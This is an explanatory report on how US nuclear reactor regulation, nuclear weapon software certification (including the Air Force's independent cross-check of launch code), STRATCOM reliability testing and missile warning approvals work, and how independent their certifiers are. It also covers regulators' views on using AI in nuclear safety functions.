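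President Trump weakened some of these protections in 2025. In February he ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to send significant regulations to the White House for review. On 23 May he signed *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and gave the NRC until November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations. The order required the agency to weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, and to cut its advisory committee to the minimum the law requires. It also called for a fast route to approval for designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense had already tested. The NRC would not re-examine risks those departments had addressed.

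In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner with years left in his term. Hanson said the president gave no cause. The administration holds that legal limits on removing such officials are unconstitutional. Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner, resigned that summer. The Senate later confirmed Ho Nieh, who had headed the NRC's reactor office and then worked for a reactor operator, and Trump made him chairman in January 2026.

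The government defends these changes by arguing that excessive caution also does harm. The May order points out that only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation, and that applicants pay for reviews by the hour. It says the agency guards against remote risks while ignoring what the country loses by not building reactors. Members of both parties in Congress share the concern about delay and backed a 2024 law to speed up licensing. The Limerick upgrade also gives the complaint some support. Plant owners had been reluctant to go first, partly because of the regulatory risk, and the old analogue equipment stayed in service while the NRC deliberated.

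Guerra and Khlaaf, specialists in safety-critical systems writing for the AI Now Institute, argue that the order reduces the regulator's independence. In their view, the government is using a supposed AI arms race to justify political control, which will distort judgements about how much radiation risk the public should accept. The order tells the NRC to reconsider two long-standing principles: that even a small dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer, and that operators must keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. Guerra and Khlaaf say nobody has proposed well-tested replacements. They also see a conflict of interest when AI companies invest in the nuclear suppliers that will power their data centres.

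The critics have a stronger case about the removal of commissioners than about deadlines. A regulator with a deadline can hire more reviewers or refuse an application that isn't ready, but a commissioner whom the president can dismiss without cause has a personal reason to avoid a refusal the president would dislike. The instruction to weigh the benefits of nuclear power also brings back a mild form of the conflict that Congress tried to remove in 1974.

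There is little evidence so far of how much this has changed technical reviews. The staff continued to question the Limerick design after the May order, and Constellation sent seven more supplements between June and October 2025. But Limerick was one upgrade to an existing plant, and its review began under the old arrangements. A politically urgent application for a new reactor would be a better test.

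### AI in safety functions

The NRC, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation set out their joint views on AI in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance, and it leaves open whether any of the three will need new rules. If one regulator accepts a system, the others are not bound to accept it. The regulators define AI as technology that learns from data or experience, which excludes conventional protection systems that follow fixed rules, such as Limerick's.

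The regulators sort uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how much the system does without people. The combinations give four regions:

| | People check or use the output | AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Region 1 | Region 2 |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | Region 3, such as help with designing safety systems | Region 4, such as AI-optimised protection algorithms |

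Regions 3 and 4 differ in whether people can verify the output in the time available. In region 4 they can't, so either the AI has to work or something more robust has to limit the damage when it fails. Putting a human "in the loop" does not move a system out of region 4 if that person has no time to check the output. Missile warning software that discards radar returns before an operator sees them would probably belong in region 4.

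The regulators do not ban AI from protection systems, but they think using it would be very hard to justify where a failure could have extreme consequences. They want engineers to use the simplest technology that will do the job, because simpler systems have fewer unknown ways to fail. Where AI is worthwhile, they suggest pairing it with conventional equipment that can contain its mistakes. Existing standards were not written with AI in mind, so they expect a company to work out which ones apply and how it will cover the gaps. They warn that several plants using the same AI system could share the same fault.

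At Limerick, Constellation simulated every combination of inputs to its module, and NRC staff still treated the module as complex. Nobody could simulate every combination of inputs to a neural network that takes in raw sensor data, because there are far too many.

AI may be used in licensing before it is used in the protection system. Microsoft, the Idaho National Laboratory and others are working on language models that draft licensing documents. Supporters expect this to save time and say engineers will still review the drafts. Guerra and Khlaaf object that engineers learn whether a plant is safe by writing the safety argument, so generating the document quickly could leave them with less understanding.

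### Which military activities fall outside NRC licensing

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 generally requires a licence to build or operate a reactor, but section 110 makes exceptions. Companies that build or run facilities under contract for the Department of Energy, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work, generally do not need one. The Department of Defense does not need one to make or acquire a reactor for military purposes with the president's authorisation under section 91, and neither the Department nor its contractors need one to use that reactor. The Act's definition of a licensable "utilization facility" excludes nuclear weapons. Naval reactors and the Department of Energy's weapons plants have separate safety arrangements.

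Under exceptions in the 1974 Act, the NRC licenses certain demonstration reactors and stores for high-level radioactive waste that belong to the Department of Energy.

The NRC can license some facilities that serve military purposes. It licenses the two private plants that make fuel for the Navy's reactors, and a commercial power station in Tennessee that produces tritium for warheads. The armed services also hold NRC licences for some of the radioactive materials they use. NRC inspectors therefore already work alongside classified military programmes.

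The area exempt from NRC licensing may soon grow. Another of the May 2025 orders required the Army to have a reactor running at a domestic base by the end of September 2028, with the Army as its regulator. A company that later wanted to sell the same design commercially could ask for the faster NRC review available to designs the military has tested.

The NRC doesn't certify missile warning software because its authority covers nuclear materials and the facilities that make or use them, not because of these exemptions. A warning computer contains no reactor fuel and controls no licensed plant, so it would remain outside that authority even if Congress repealed section 110. To give the NRC this job, Congress would have to write a new mandate and pay for expertise in sensors, military communications and attack assessment that the agency has never needed.

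## Who certifies the software and procedures that carry a nuclear launch order?

Each armed service certifies its own software and procedures. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), which applies to all of them, defines certification as a determination by the military department concerned that procedures, equipment or software can safely do their job. The department must make this determination before anyone uses them in nuclear operations. The Air Force has published much of its method, and some of its rules are stricter than those of the FAA or the NRC about keeping a program's checker separate from its author.

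The services certify against four standards of nuclear surety, the military's term for keeping weapons safe, secure and under control. The standards require measures to prevent a nuclear yield in an accident, deliberate arming or launch without authority, inadvertent arming or launch, and unauthorised access "by physical or digital means". The instruction defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it won't happen. All four concern the "never" half of "always/never". The services measure the "always" half, whether a genuine order would get through, separately under rules from STRATCOM.

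### The four parts of design certification

The U.S. Air Force sets out its procedure in *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), an instruction it last changed in March 2026. The instruction divides certification into a design stage, which the programme manager must complete, and an operational stage, for which the command that will use the system is responsible. Design certification has up to four parts, depending on the item.

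| Part | What it establishes | Who grants it |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | The weapon works properly with the aircraft, missile or building that holds it | Surety and Certification Division, Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center |
| Nuclear safety design | Hardware and software meet the safety criteria | Weapons Safety Division, Air Force Safety Center |
| Weapon system safety rules | Operating restrictions keep the system within the four surety standards | The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment, on a draft from the Nuclear Weapon System Surety Group |
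| Technical orders | The written procedures are complete, accurate and safe | The agency that manages technical orders for that system |

When every required part is complete, the commander of the Nuclear Weapons Center signs a summary letter. The using command then trains its people, screens them for reliability and puts the first unit through an inspection. If the unit passes, the Center marks the item "Nuclear" on its Master Nuclear Certification List, and crews may use it in nuclear operations. An item that has passed only the design stage is listed as "Design", and crews may not use it in nuclear operations.

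Nuclear safety design is the part that matters most for software, and the instruction names the Safety Center as the Air Force's "independent agency" for it. The center doesn't buy or build weapons, so it is independent of the programme offices. But it belongs to the Air Force, and its head, the Chief of Safety, answers to the same chief of staff as the rest of the service.

The Nuclear Weapons Center has a weaker claim to independence. It has housed the offices that maintain the Minuteman III missile and develop its replacement, Sentinel. For several years its commander was also the Air Force's programme executive officer for strategic systems, so he could be signing the certification of a missile that his own staff were trying to deliver. One of the Center's directorates also writes and publishes technical orders for nuclear weapons. The commander's conflict of interest is limited because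 he signs only after the other approvals are in, and his own staff can't supply the safety letter, but he could still pressure them over compatibility.

Procedures get a less independent check than software. The programme manager must ensure that the responsible agency writes the technical orders, and the programme office's chief engineer approves any update that could affect certification. The Safety Center and the surety group set limits that the procedures must respect. Inspectors test the procedures in practice by watching crews carry them out, but this happens after the design approvals.

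The process also depends on the programme manager to start it. He and the using command decide whether a new system or a modification might affect certification, and he then sends the Nuclear Weapons Center an impact statement. The Center passes this to the Safety Center and the other offices concerned, and they decide what the programme has to do. If the manager doesn't recognise that a change matters, the certifiers may never see it. The FAA had much the same problem with the 737 MAX. Inspections and deficiency reports may catch the omission later.

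### A software change under the strictest check

The U.S. Air Force sets out the detailed software rules in *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), a manual it revised in 2022. The rules focus on "critical signals", the actions or messages that help ready, launch, release or make safe a nuclear weapon. Any program that can start, alter or validate such a signal should undergo Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA). So should any program that shares unprotected memory with such a program, because a fault in one could corrupt the other.

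Suppose a contractor rewrites some code in a bomber and fixes an occasional delay in its response. When a crew member consents to prearm a weapon, this code turns the movement of a switch into a digital message.

The programme office first traces the signal from the crew member to the weapon, listing every component it passes through and how each could affect the signal. The Safety Center reads this analysis and decides how thorough the check must be. The code creates a critical signal, so it requires Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA).

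The programme office then chooses an organisation to do the checking, and the Safety Center has to agree that it is independent. The manual asks for technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer, and its rules are unusually specific:

- The developer and the verifier may not belong to the same company.
- If both are government bodies, they may not share a manager below the head of a major command or the director of an agency.
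- The developer may not take on a former member of the verification team for three years, or for the length of the latest software release cycle if that is longer.
- Every member of the verification team must sign an agreement not to disclose its requirements, procedures or methods.

The rehiring limit applies only to work on the same program, so the contractor could employ the person elsewhere. The independence rules set no waiting period for a programmer who moves the other way, from the developer to the verifier, even though that person might end up checking their own code.

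The verifier turns the Air Force's general safety criteria into detailed requirements for this program. One requirement might be that the code never sends a prearm message unless the switch has moved. The verifier must also design its own tests for sabotage and unintended behaviour. The programme office may show it the developer's versions of these tests only after the verifier has written its own, presumably so that it doesn't miss the same problems the developer missed. The Safety Center approves the plan before the work begins.

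The verifier also assembles its own tools, obtaining them from the original suppliers wherever possible. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions a processor can run, could insert malicious code that appears nowhere in the source. If the verifier copied the developer's compiler, it would copy any tampering too. The two organisations may share a laboratory if they have a good reason and government oversight, but not use it at the same time.

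The team then reads the source code and tests whether the new version does what it should. It must also verify that the system performs authorised functions only when someone has authorised them, "and nothing else". A saboteur might have written the code to send a prearm message on a particular date, and ordinary tests would miss this unless someone set the clock to that day. Someone reading the code might notice a comparison with a date that no requirement explains. The team must also examine every component that exchanges data with the modified software, because a faster signal might confuse a receiver that expected the old delay.

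None of this can prove that a large program has no hidden behaviour. The FAA calls the same difficulty innocuity in its work on learned software. NSCCA manages it partly through design rules that separate critical code from the rest, so the team has less to read.

The final tests run on hardware equivalent to the real aircraft's, or on a simulation that the verifier can show is equivalent. The verifier should then compile its own copy of the program from the source code and compare it, bit for bit, with the one the developer delivered. Any unexplained difference means the Air Force may be about to install something other than what the verifier checked. Oddly for such a valuable step, the manual says only that the verifier "should" make this comparison, whereas it uses "shall" for the rules on independence.

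The verifier reports ordinary faults to the programme office. These reports should not reveal which test found a fault, because the developer might then learn to satisfy the test without fixing the cause. If a fault looks like sabotage, the verifier must report it directly to the Safety Center. It must also send the Safety Center its full report. The programme office submits its own evaluation of the change, and the Safety Center decides whether to issue the certification letter.

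On paper, NSCCA is a demanding procedure. DO-178C lets a colleague of the programmer verify the most critical airliner software, and the NRC's guidance lets the verifiers work for the company that wrote the code. NSCCA forbids both. But the Air Force publishes only its rules and not the verification reports, whereas the NRC published its dispute with Constellation over the module at Limerick. So outsiders can't tell how often a verifier finds a serious fault or how often the Safety Center withholds its letter.

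### Less critical software, and what counts as safe

Much of the software around a launch order gets a lighter check. The next level down is Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE), which the Air Force uses for programs that handle targeting data, provide certain navigation information or test weapon components. The verifier must be just as independent but looks for unintentional errors and may use the developer's requirements and tests.

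If an update does not change critical software, the Safety Center may ask only for regression testing, which means rerunning old tests to see whether the update has broken anything. The developer can do this testing itself. The Safety Center can also order regression testing when several small changes, each harmless on its own, might together affect a critical signal.

A program that carries a critical signal may be exempt from NSCCA if it can't meaningfully affect the signal. For example, a converter may pass along an encrypted prearm message without being able to read it. If the converter garbles the message, the receiver will reject it. The exemption is a sensible way to save effort if the encryption works and the receiver does check the message.

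Rejecting the message counts as safe under the manual even if the president did order a strike, because the manual classes a launch signal that fails to arrive as a reliability failure, which does not generally affect safety. A failed command to make a weapon safe does affect safety, because it leaves the weapon armed after the crew has changed its mind. The Safety Center therefore certifies that software will not help to fire a weapon without authority. Its letter is much weaker evidence that the weapon would fire when the president wanted it to.

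The rules are also clearer about the last steps in carrying out an order than the first. The manual's list of critical signals begins with the entry of a code that unlocks the weapon and does not include receipt of an emergency action message. For intercontinental missiles, a U.S. Air Force instruction applies both the certification programme and the software manual to targeting software, but refers readers to a separate support document for testing and deploying the software that processes messages from higher authority. Message software may still be subject to NSCCA, since some messages carry data needed to authorise a weapon's use and the manual covers such data in general terms.

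Above the launch crew, the Air Force groups its nuclear command communications into a single "weapon system". Its policy makes Global Strike Command, which operates the bombers and missiles, responsible for that system. Certification of the network falls mainly under STRATCOM's classified rules. Missile warning software, which helps a president decide whether to give an order, carries no critical signal and is a separate matter.

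### The Energy Department, the NSA and the Pentagon

Other agencies take part in some of these decisions through the Air Force's Nuclear Weapon System Surety Group, which studies each weapon system and drafts its safety rules. The group's members come from the Air Force staff, the commands concerned, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the Department of Energy. The Energy Department's representatives answer to a different cabinet secretary, so they can object without endangering an Air Force career. But the group's chair comes from the Air Force Safety Center, the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center prepares technical analysis for it, and the group can only propose rules.

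The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment must approve the rules for a nuclear weapon system before the Air Force may use it with real weapons. The U.S. Air Force (2023) rules for the Minuteman III, for example, begin with the Secretary of Defense directing the Secretary of the Air Force to implement them. This approval means that the service that wants the weapon does not make the decision itself. But the Under Secretary is also the Pentagon's chief buyer, and one of his assistants both oversees how the services certify nuclear systems and plans the modernisation of the stockpile. The Senate committee behind the creation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted a similar combination of roles for weapons in 1974.

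The Energy Department has more power over the weapon itself. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) approves a document called a Major Assembly Release, which Sandia National Laboratories prepares. The document states that a weapon is satisfactory for release to the Department of Defense for particular uses, and lists any limits on those uses. It also covers the connection between the weapon and the aircraft or missile. An agency outside the Department of Defense can therefore withhold an approval that the Air Force needs. This power is probably the closest existing equivalent to an outside veto over the equipment at the end of the launch chain, but it doesn't cover the communications network.

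The Energy Department is outside the Air Force, but its laboratories design the weapon. It also qualifies the software it writes for its own equipment. The U.S. Air Force manual exempts such software from further Air Force design certification as long as it runs in the same conditions and on the same kind of system as before. The exemption no longer applies if the Air Force moves the software to different hardware.

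Under a similar arrangement, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Department of Defense, both creates and certifies the keys, codes and algorithms in the equipment it supplies. Asking the Air Force to repeat the NSA's work might add little, because the NSA has deep expertise in this area.

The Department's inspector general has evaluated how well one of these shared arrangements works, the one covering the aircraft equipment that monitors a nuclear weapon in flight and controls its arming. According to CBRNE Central, the evaluators examined whether testing of that equipment met both departments' certification requirements. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Aircraft Monitor and Control System's Nuclear Certification* (2021) records that the Air Force agreed with the recommendations. To close them, it had to supply an updated memorandum of understanding,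 a revised charter for the group that manages the equipment, an annual schedule of joint tests and the results of a study. Those remedies suggest loose coordination between the departments more than dangerous equipment. The evaluation also shows that someone outside the certification chain checks whether the services follow it.

### The Navy

The Navy must meet the same four standards, and the same Under Secretary must approve its safety rules. But the Department of Defense instruction lets each service set its own design criteria and does not prescribe how to verify software. It does not require the Navy to adopt the Air Force's ban on using the same company to develop and verify software, or the Air Force's limit on rehiring.

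The Navy's Strategic Systems Programs develops the submarine-launched Trident missile and supports it in service. Its directors have told Congress that they also act as the Navy's regulator for the readiness of its nuclear forces. This gives one admiral a complete view of the system and makes it clear who is accountable. It also combines development with regulation, which the Air Force at least partly separates by giving its Safety Center the decision on design. The Navy may still check its launch code well, because Strategic Systems Programs could hire an outside verifier under its own rules.

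### How far the Air Force's separation goes

The five questions for assessing a certifier have quite different answers for the verification team and the Safety Center, so it helps to consider the two together.

The programme office appoints the verifier, which is a weakness even though the Safety Center can reject its choice. An office under pressure to deliver might keep proposing competent but undemanding teams, and the Safety Center would have to find a reason to object. The Air Force appoints the Safety Center's leaders. The Chief of Safety is in charge of the service's whole nuclear surety programme (U.S. Air Force, 2020), so he has standing within the service, but he has no protection like the fixed term of an NRC commissioner.

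The manual leaves a bigger gap in funding. It requires the verifier to be financially independent of the developer, which prevents a contractor from cutting its checker's budget. It does not require the same independence from the programme office, which selects both organisations and wants the work finished. If the office pays for the verification out of its own budget, it can delay or shrink the effort when costs rise. The Safety Center would notice a missing report, but it might find it harder to notice that a team had spent three months on a code review that needed six.

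Access is the strongest part of the arrangement. The verifier works from source code, and the programme office must give it all the data it needs to judge whether the software complies. The one significant restriction is that, for new systems, the verifier should ask to see neighbouring software only if it recognises a possible effect on safety. It may be unable to recognise that effect without seeing the neighbouring software first.

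The verifier can't refuse approval, but the Safety Center can, by withholding a letter the Air Force needs to complete the certification. A programme office that can't meet a software requirement may still seek a deviation. The Safety Center weighs any departure from the criteria by its likelihood, its consequences and its effect on operational needs, and a designated management authority formally accepts the remaining risk. Every certifier, including the FAA, has to allow some exceptions. But unlike the FAA, which gains nothing when an airline gets its aircraft sooner, the Air Force receives the weapon whose risk it accepts.

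The verifier sends its findings to the Safety Center without going through the developer. The services send risk assessments to the Under Secretary's office, which prepares annual reports on surety and certification for the president or Congress, as directed. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who is separate from the services, also reports on the cybersecurity of nuclear command and control systems and their ability to survive an attack. But the Air Force's rules provide no way for the verifier to report directly to Congress or to an agency outside the Department.

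The Air Force requires the checker of software that creates a critical signal to be highly independent of the programmer but only moderately independent of the customer. Its rule for government bodies allows the developer and verifier to share a boss at the head of a major command. Two organisations within Air Force Materiel Command, which buys, tests and maintains most of the service's weapons, could therefore build and check the same program as long as their chains of command met only at the top.

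### Measuring whether an order would get through

STRATCOM sets the rules for testing the other half of "always/never". They are in its instruction SI 526-01, of June 2020, and a redacted copy is available as *Guidelines for Nuclear Weapon System Operational Testing and Reporting* (Nautilus Institute, 2025). According to the institute, most of the document remains classified. Its director, Peter Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, quotes much of what STRATCOM did release. (He is a different writer from Hays, whose work on certification appears earlier.)

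The instruction defines the reliability of command and control procedures as the probability that crews will receive a valid emergency action message and do everything necessary to commit a weapon. The period measured begins when someone transmits the message and ends when the weapon leaves. During that time, the crew must receive and decode the message, confirm it is genuine, and unlock the weapon if it has a coded lock. The services must estimate the chance that crews receive the message and the chance that they complete the steps in time. Where feasible, a missile flight test should begin with a practice message to test the whole sequence.

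Each service chooses how to calculate the figure, subject to STRATCOM's approval. The instruction allows a cumulative, moving or weighted average, though the result should closely resemble the current force. The choice can change the figure substantially. Suppose a procedure works 99% of the time for nine years and 90% of the time in the tenth, with the same number of tests each year. The cumulative average is still 98.1%, even though the latest year's figure is 90%. STRATCOM's approval could prevent a service from choosing the most flattering method, but Hayes points out that different methods also make it hard to compare services.

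STRATCOM redacted many of the figures that an outsider would need to judge the tests, including how many tests the services must run and how confident they must be in the results. It did release the grading thresholds for the radio link between the missile sites and an airborne launch control system, which can send launch commands to intercontinental missiles if their underground control centres fail. STRATCOM grades this link over twelve months, in exercises called Giant Ball, and treats 99% as fully satisfactory and anything below 96% as unacceptable.

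Those grades mean little without the number of attempts. A link that works 96% of the time has a 36% chance of recording no failures in 25 independent attempts, which would earn it the top grade. With 100 attempts, its chance of scoring 99% or better falls to about 9%.

A service that can't run enough tests of a weapon system must ask STRATCOM for a waiver and explain the added risk. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E)* (2023) follows the same guidelines, so they have shaped how the Air Force tests its missiles. STRATCOM is a better judge of these results than a programme office would be, because it plans strikes with the services' figures and an inflated number could ruin a plan. But the services collect the data. The stated purpose of the command-procedure figure is to reveal deficiencies and trends, and it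 does not work as a pass mark for new software.

Hayes mainly criticizes STRATCOM for leaving this figure out when it calculates how likely a weapon is to reach its target. In his example, a missile has a 90% chance of working and its crew has an 85% chance of receiving and carrying out the order. If the two are independent, the chance that both happen is 76.5%, but the planning calculation would use 90%. He thinks this could give commanders, and especially a president, false confidence in a nuclear attack. Keeping the figures separate is defensible if planners later combine them, since it shows whether a problem lies in the missile or in receiving and carrying out the order. The instruction, as Hayes quotes it, includes no step for combining them.

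His stronger argument, about wartime conditions, comes from a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense. Carter thought nobody could give a single meaningful probability that communications would work during a nuclear attack, because a link might fail and recover several times as explosions disrupted radio, aircraft moved in and out of range, and batteries ran down. Peacetime exercises can't reproduce these conditions. General John Hyten, then commander of STRATCOM, told Congress in 2019 that he had never lost contact with the nuclear forces in 27 months. He added that he couldn't effectively explain the system's reliability, since the system dated from 50 years earlier and had come together through different kinds of pathways and structures.

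## Who approves missile warning software?

Published records show two approvals for missile warning systems. The command that operates a sensor accepts it into service, and U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM) then certifies it as a source of attack warning. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reviews the tests but can't stop either approval. The Air Force's nuclear safety certification, which has strict rules on who may check the code, probably doesn't apply to this software.

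### Why the launch software rules probably leave out warning

The U.S. Air Force manual on nuclear weapon software applies to programs that handle data used to target, prearm, arm, launch, release, authorise or monitor the use of a nuclear weapon, or to make one safe. It also covers chips that do the same work, some software that controls essential facilities, and software that tests the connections to a warhead. Other programs are included if they exchange data with any of this software.

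Missile warning is not on the list. A warning might lead the president to authorise a strike, but the manual uses "authorize" for entering the code that unlocks the weapon, or a similar step, which happens after the software has issued its warning.

The manual's exemption for aircraft mission-planning software supports this reading. That software needs no nuclear safety certification because a crew member later enters the targeting data into the weapon system and so supplies the human intent. By the same logic, a president who hears a warning and orders a strike supplies the intent, so the warning software needs no certification either.

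That conclusion is an inference and may be wrong. A warning computer might send data directly to a machine that also handles launch commands, which could put it in the final category. But for that category the manual refers readers to its rules on regression testing, which the developer can do itself. Even then, the Air Force might not require an independent team to read the warning code.

Another rule might require an equivalent check. The Space Force follows the Air Force manual only until it issues its own. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI13-550* (2014), a general instruction on nuclear command and control, doesn't appear to require one, since its stated purpose is to coordinate planning, budgeting and upkeep. STRATCOM's classified directives are more likely to contain such a rule.

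The reasoning behind the exemption works better for mission planning than for warning, because a crew member can compare target coordinates with written orders before entering them. A president has only minutes to decide whether to believe the people who report incoming missiles, and he can't check for the missiles himself.

### How the infrared satellites entered service

The best-documented approvals are for SBIRS, the infrared warning system. Its first sensors are carried on other satellites in highly elliptical orbits (HEO), and later ones have their own satellites in geosynchronous orbit (GEO). STRATCOM certified the first payload, HEO-1, in December 2008, according to Lockheed Martin (2008), the main contractor. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Warning Goes Up a Notch* reported that the Air Force accepted HEO-2 the next summer and that STRATCOM gave the final approval in August.

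The Air Force launched GEO-1, the first geosynchronous satellite, in May 2011 and spent a year checking it and tuning its sensors. According to SpaceNews (2013), the Air Force attributed the long delay to an onboard communications problem that a software update could correct. From June to August 2012, the programme office tested the satellite with the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, which is separate from the offices that buy equipment. A trial period with the operating crews began on 27 September, and the test centre ran its own formal evaluation during the first two weeks. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force planned to feed live data from the satellite into the military's operational networks for the first time during this trial, and expected STRATCOM to declare the system proven that autumn.

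In December 2012 DOT&E completed a classified report that identified an unresolved deficiency in the system's suitability, which covers matters such as reliability, maintenance and training. DOT&E would not call the system suitable until the Air Force had fixed the deficiency. The Air Force ran another trial in April and May 2013, accepted the satellite, GEO-1, on 17 May, and recommended that STRATCOM certify it. According to DOT&E, STRATCOM certified GEO-1 and its ground system for Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment on 23 August.

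This is good evidence that a reviewer outside the Air Force can delay a warning system. But STRATCOM certified the system before the Air Force had resolved all nine of DOT&E's recommendations. After the certification, DOT&E judged that the Air Force had dealt with one, was working on five and had made too little progress on three. One of those three was to verify that new procedures had fixed a reliability problem.

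DOT&E also reported that SBIRS had detected every missile event in the tests, both real and simulated. The public summary gives no rate of false warnings, and the trials, which lasted 95 days in total, were too short to measure a low one. A system that produces one serious false warning a year on average, at random times, has a 77% chance of producing none in 95 days. Testers can simulate situations that didn't occur during the trials, but only those they think to include.

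The Air Force has used much the same process for the ground software. Block 10, a release that brought data from all the infrared satellites into one station, went through a trial in the summer of 2016 while the old system kept running. DOT&E reports that the trial used real events, simulated sensor data and recordings of past events. Testers who play recordings into a warning system must keep them separate from live data, because test data can cause a false warning, as it did in 1979.

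DOT&E sent classified memos about cybersecurity problems in SBIRS to senior Air Force commanders in May 2016 and to the Secretary of the Air Force in June. The Air Force accepted Block 10 on 2 December, according to its *New SBIRS Block 10 Ground System achieves operational acceptance* (2016). In its public report for that year, DOT&E still urged the Air Force to pay for enough cybersecurity staff and tools to defend the system.

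The next release, Block 20, changed how the software suppressed clutter and background in the sensor data so that SBIRS could detect dimmer targets. This is the part of the software that matters most for false and missed warnings, because a mistake in the filter could hide a real missile or let something harmless through as a possible one. DOT&E judged after a first look at the 2019 test data that Block 20 had performed well, although it missed the required thresholds on some measures. DOT&E did not publish which thresholds it missed or by how much. The Air Force also could not simulate some emerging threats during the test.

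The test centre issued its classified report on Block 20 on 28 August 2019, and operational acceptance came the next day. Officials had probably seen the results beforehand, and software that falls short of a few targets may still be much better than the version it replaces. But DOT&E was still analysing the data when Block 20 was accepted, so its own report could affect only how the Air Force used the software and what it developed next.

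It is less clear who certified the later satellites. Space Operations Command's *Newest missile warning satellite accepted for operations* (2022) records that the command, which then ran the satellites for the Space Force, accepted GEO-5 and presented it to US Space Command for use. The Space Force's buying organisation transferred GEO-6 to Space Operations Command in March 2023. On 25 April 2025 the Space Force accepted the SBIRS Survivable Endurable Evolution (S2E2), a mobile ground system that crews could use if an attack disabled the fixed stations. The announcement in SatNews states that S2E2 supports the attack-warning network that STRATCOM certifies, but neither this nor the GEO-5 announcement mentions a STRATCOM certificate.

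STRATCOM may have certified these systems without publicity. In 2026, Hays listed SBIRS among the certified systems, which suggests that the process continues. Alternatively, some of the responsibility may have moved in 2019, when the Department re-established US Space Command and gave it most of STRATCOM's space work. For S2E2, the public record shows only that the Space Force accepted it.

### Why it matters that the certifier is the user

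Lockheed Martin said STRATCOM's certificate for HEO-2 showed that the sensor and its ground systems could provide "timely, accurate and unambiguous warning data". STRATCOM's own instruction required attack warning to have these qualities. They are properties of the system's output, so a certifier could judge them from test results without reading any code. According to DOT&E, STRATCOM planned to use the Air Force's operational test results for its decision on GEO-1.

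No public account of these certifications describes a separate team searching the source code for sabotage, as NSCCA requires for launch software. STRATCOM may arrange such a search in secret. The published tests would show whether a warning system normally works and might reveal ways for an attacker to break in, but they would be much less likely to reveal sabotage.

STRATCOM has some independence because it does not build the satellites or run the office that buys them, and a contractor can't choose a more lenient certifier. But when STRATCOM certified GEO-1, one of its components was the organisation that used SBIRS to warn the president. In 2019, DOT&E still called STRATCOM the system's primary customer.

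As a customer, STRATCOM has good reasons to want accurate warning, but it may not weigh errors as an outsider would. Suppose a new filter detects dimmer missiles but also doubles the number of harmless signals that crews have to reject. STRATCOM might sensibly accept it, since a missed attack could destroy the forces it commands and trained crews reject nearly all harmless signals. A certifier responsible for preventing accidental war would want to know how often tired crews fail to reject a harmless signal during a crisis. The United States does not leave aircraft certification to airlines, although they also have every reason to want safe aircraft.

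There is no public example of STRATCOM refusing to certify a warning system. STRATCOM certified GEO-1 three months after the Air Force accepted it, an interval that might reflect close scrutiny or ordinary paperwork. STRATCOM would find it hard to refuse certification once the operating command had accepted a system and crews had begun to rely on it.

### What the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can do

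Congress created this office in 1983, after the services had sent some weapons to troops without adequate testing. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, gives the M16 rifle as an example. The director is a civilian whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. By law he reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and sends an annual report to Congress. He has a right to the Department's test records, and the law bars him from responsibility for developmental testing so that he does not judge his own work.

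The services run most of the tests. For a major programme, the director must approve the plan before operational testing can begin and report on the results before the Department decides on full-rate production. He can therefore insist on a better test, but he can't stop a command from using the system. The law also provides for cases in which the Department puts a system into use before he has reported, and he must then report as soon as practicable.

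The limit on production has little effect on missile warning. It gives the director influence over a fighter aircraft, because the Department wants to buy hundreds more after the test. The Air Force bought only six geosynchronous SBIRS satellites, and a ground station needs only one working copy of its software, plus a backup, so the important decision is whether to switch the software on.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows that the office approved 87 test plans and 28 broader test strategies during the year and rejected one of each because the programmes lacked the resources to validate their simulations. That is a sensible reason for refusal, and it matters for missile warning because testers can present a large attack only in simulation. The office also judged only four of the 11 systems it could assess to be fully effective in operation. In ten of its 28 reports on individual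 systems, it lacked enough data to judge at least one major aspect of performance.

### The cuts to the testing office

On 28 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E. His order described some of its work as redundant and not required by law, and he concluded that the office was slowing the delivery of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. He cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and gave it seven days to end its contractor support. By September the number of posts had risen to 45. These figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), as reported in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

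The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later. The cuts to the office don't explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, some had merged and the Department had cancelled others. But the list had stayed between 237 and 266 for four years, when programmes would also have finished, merged or been cancelled. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults, though it did not identify one that had.

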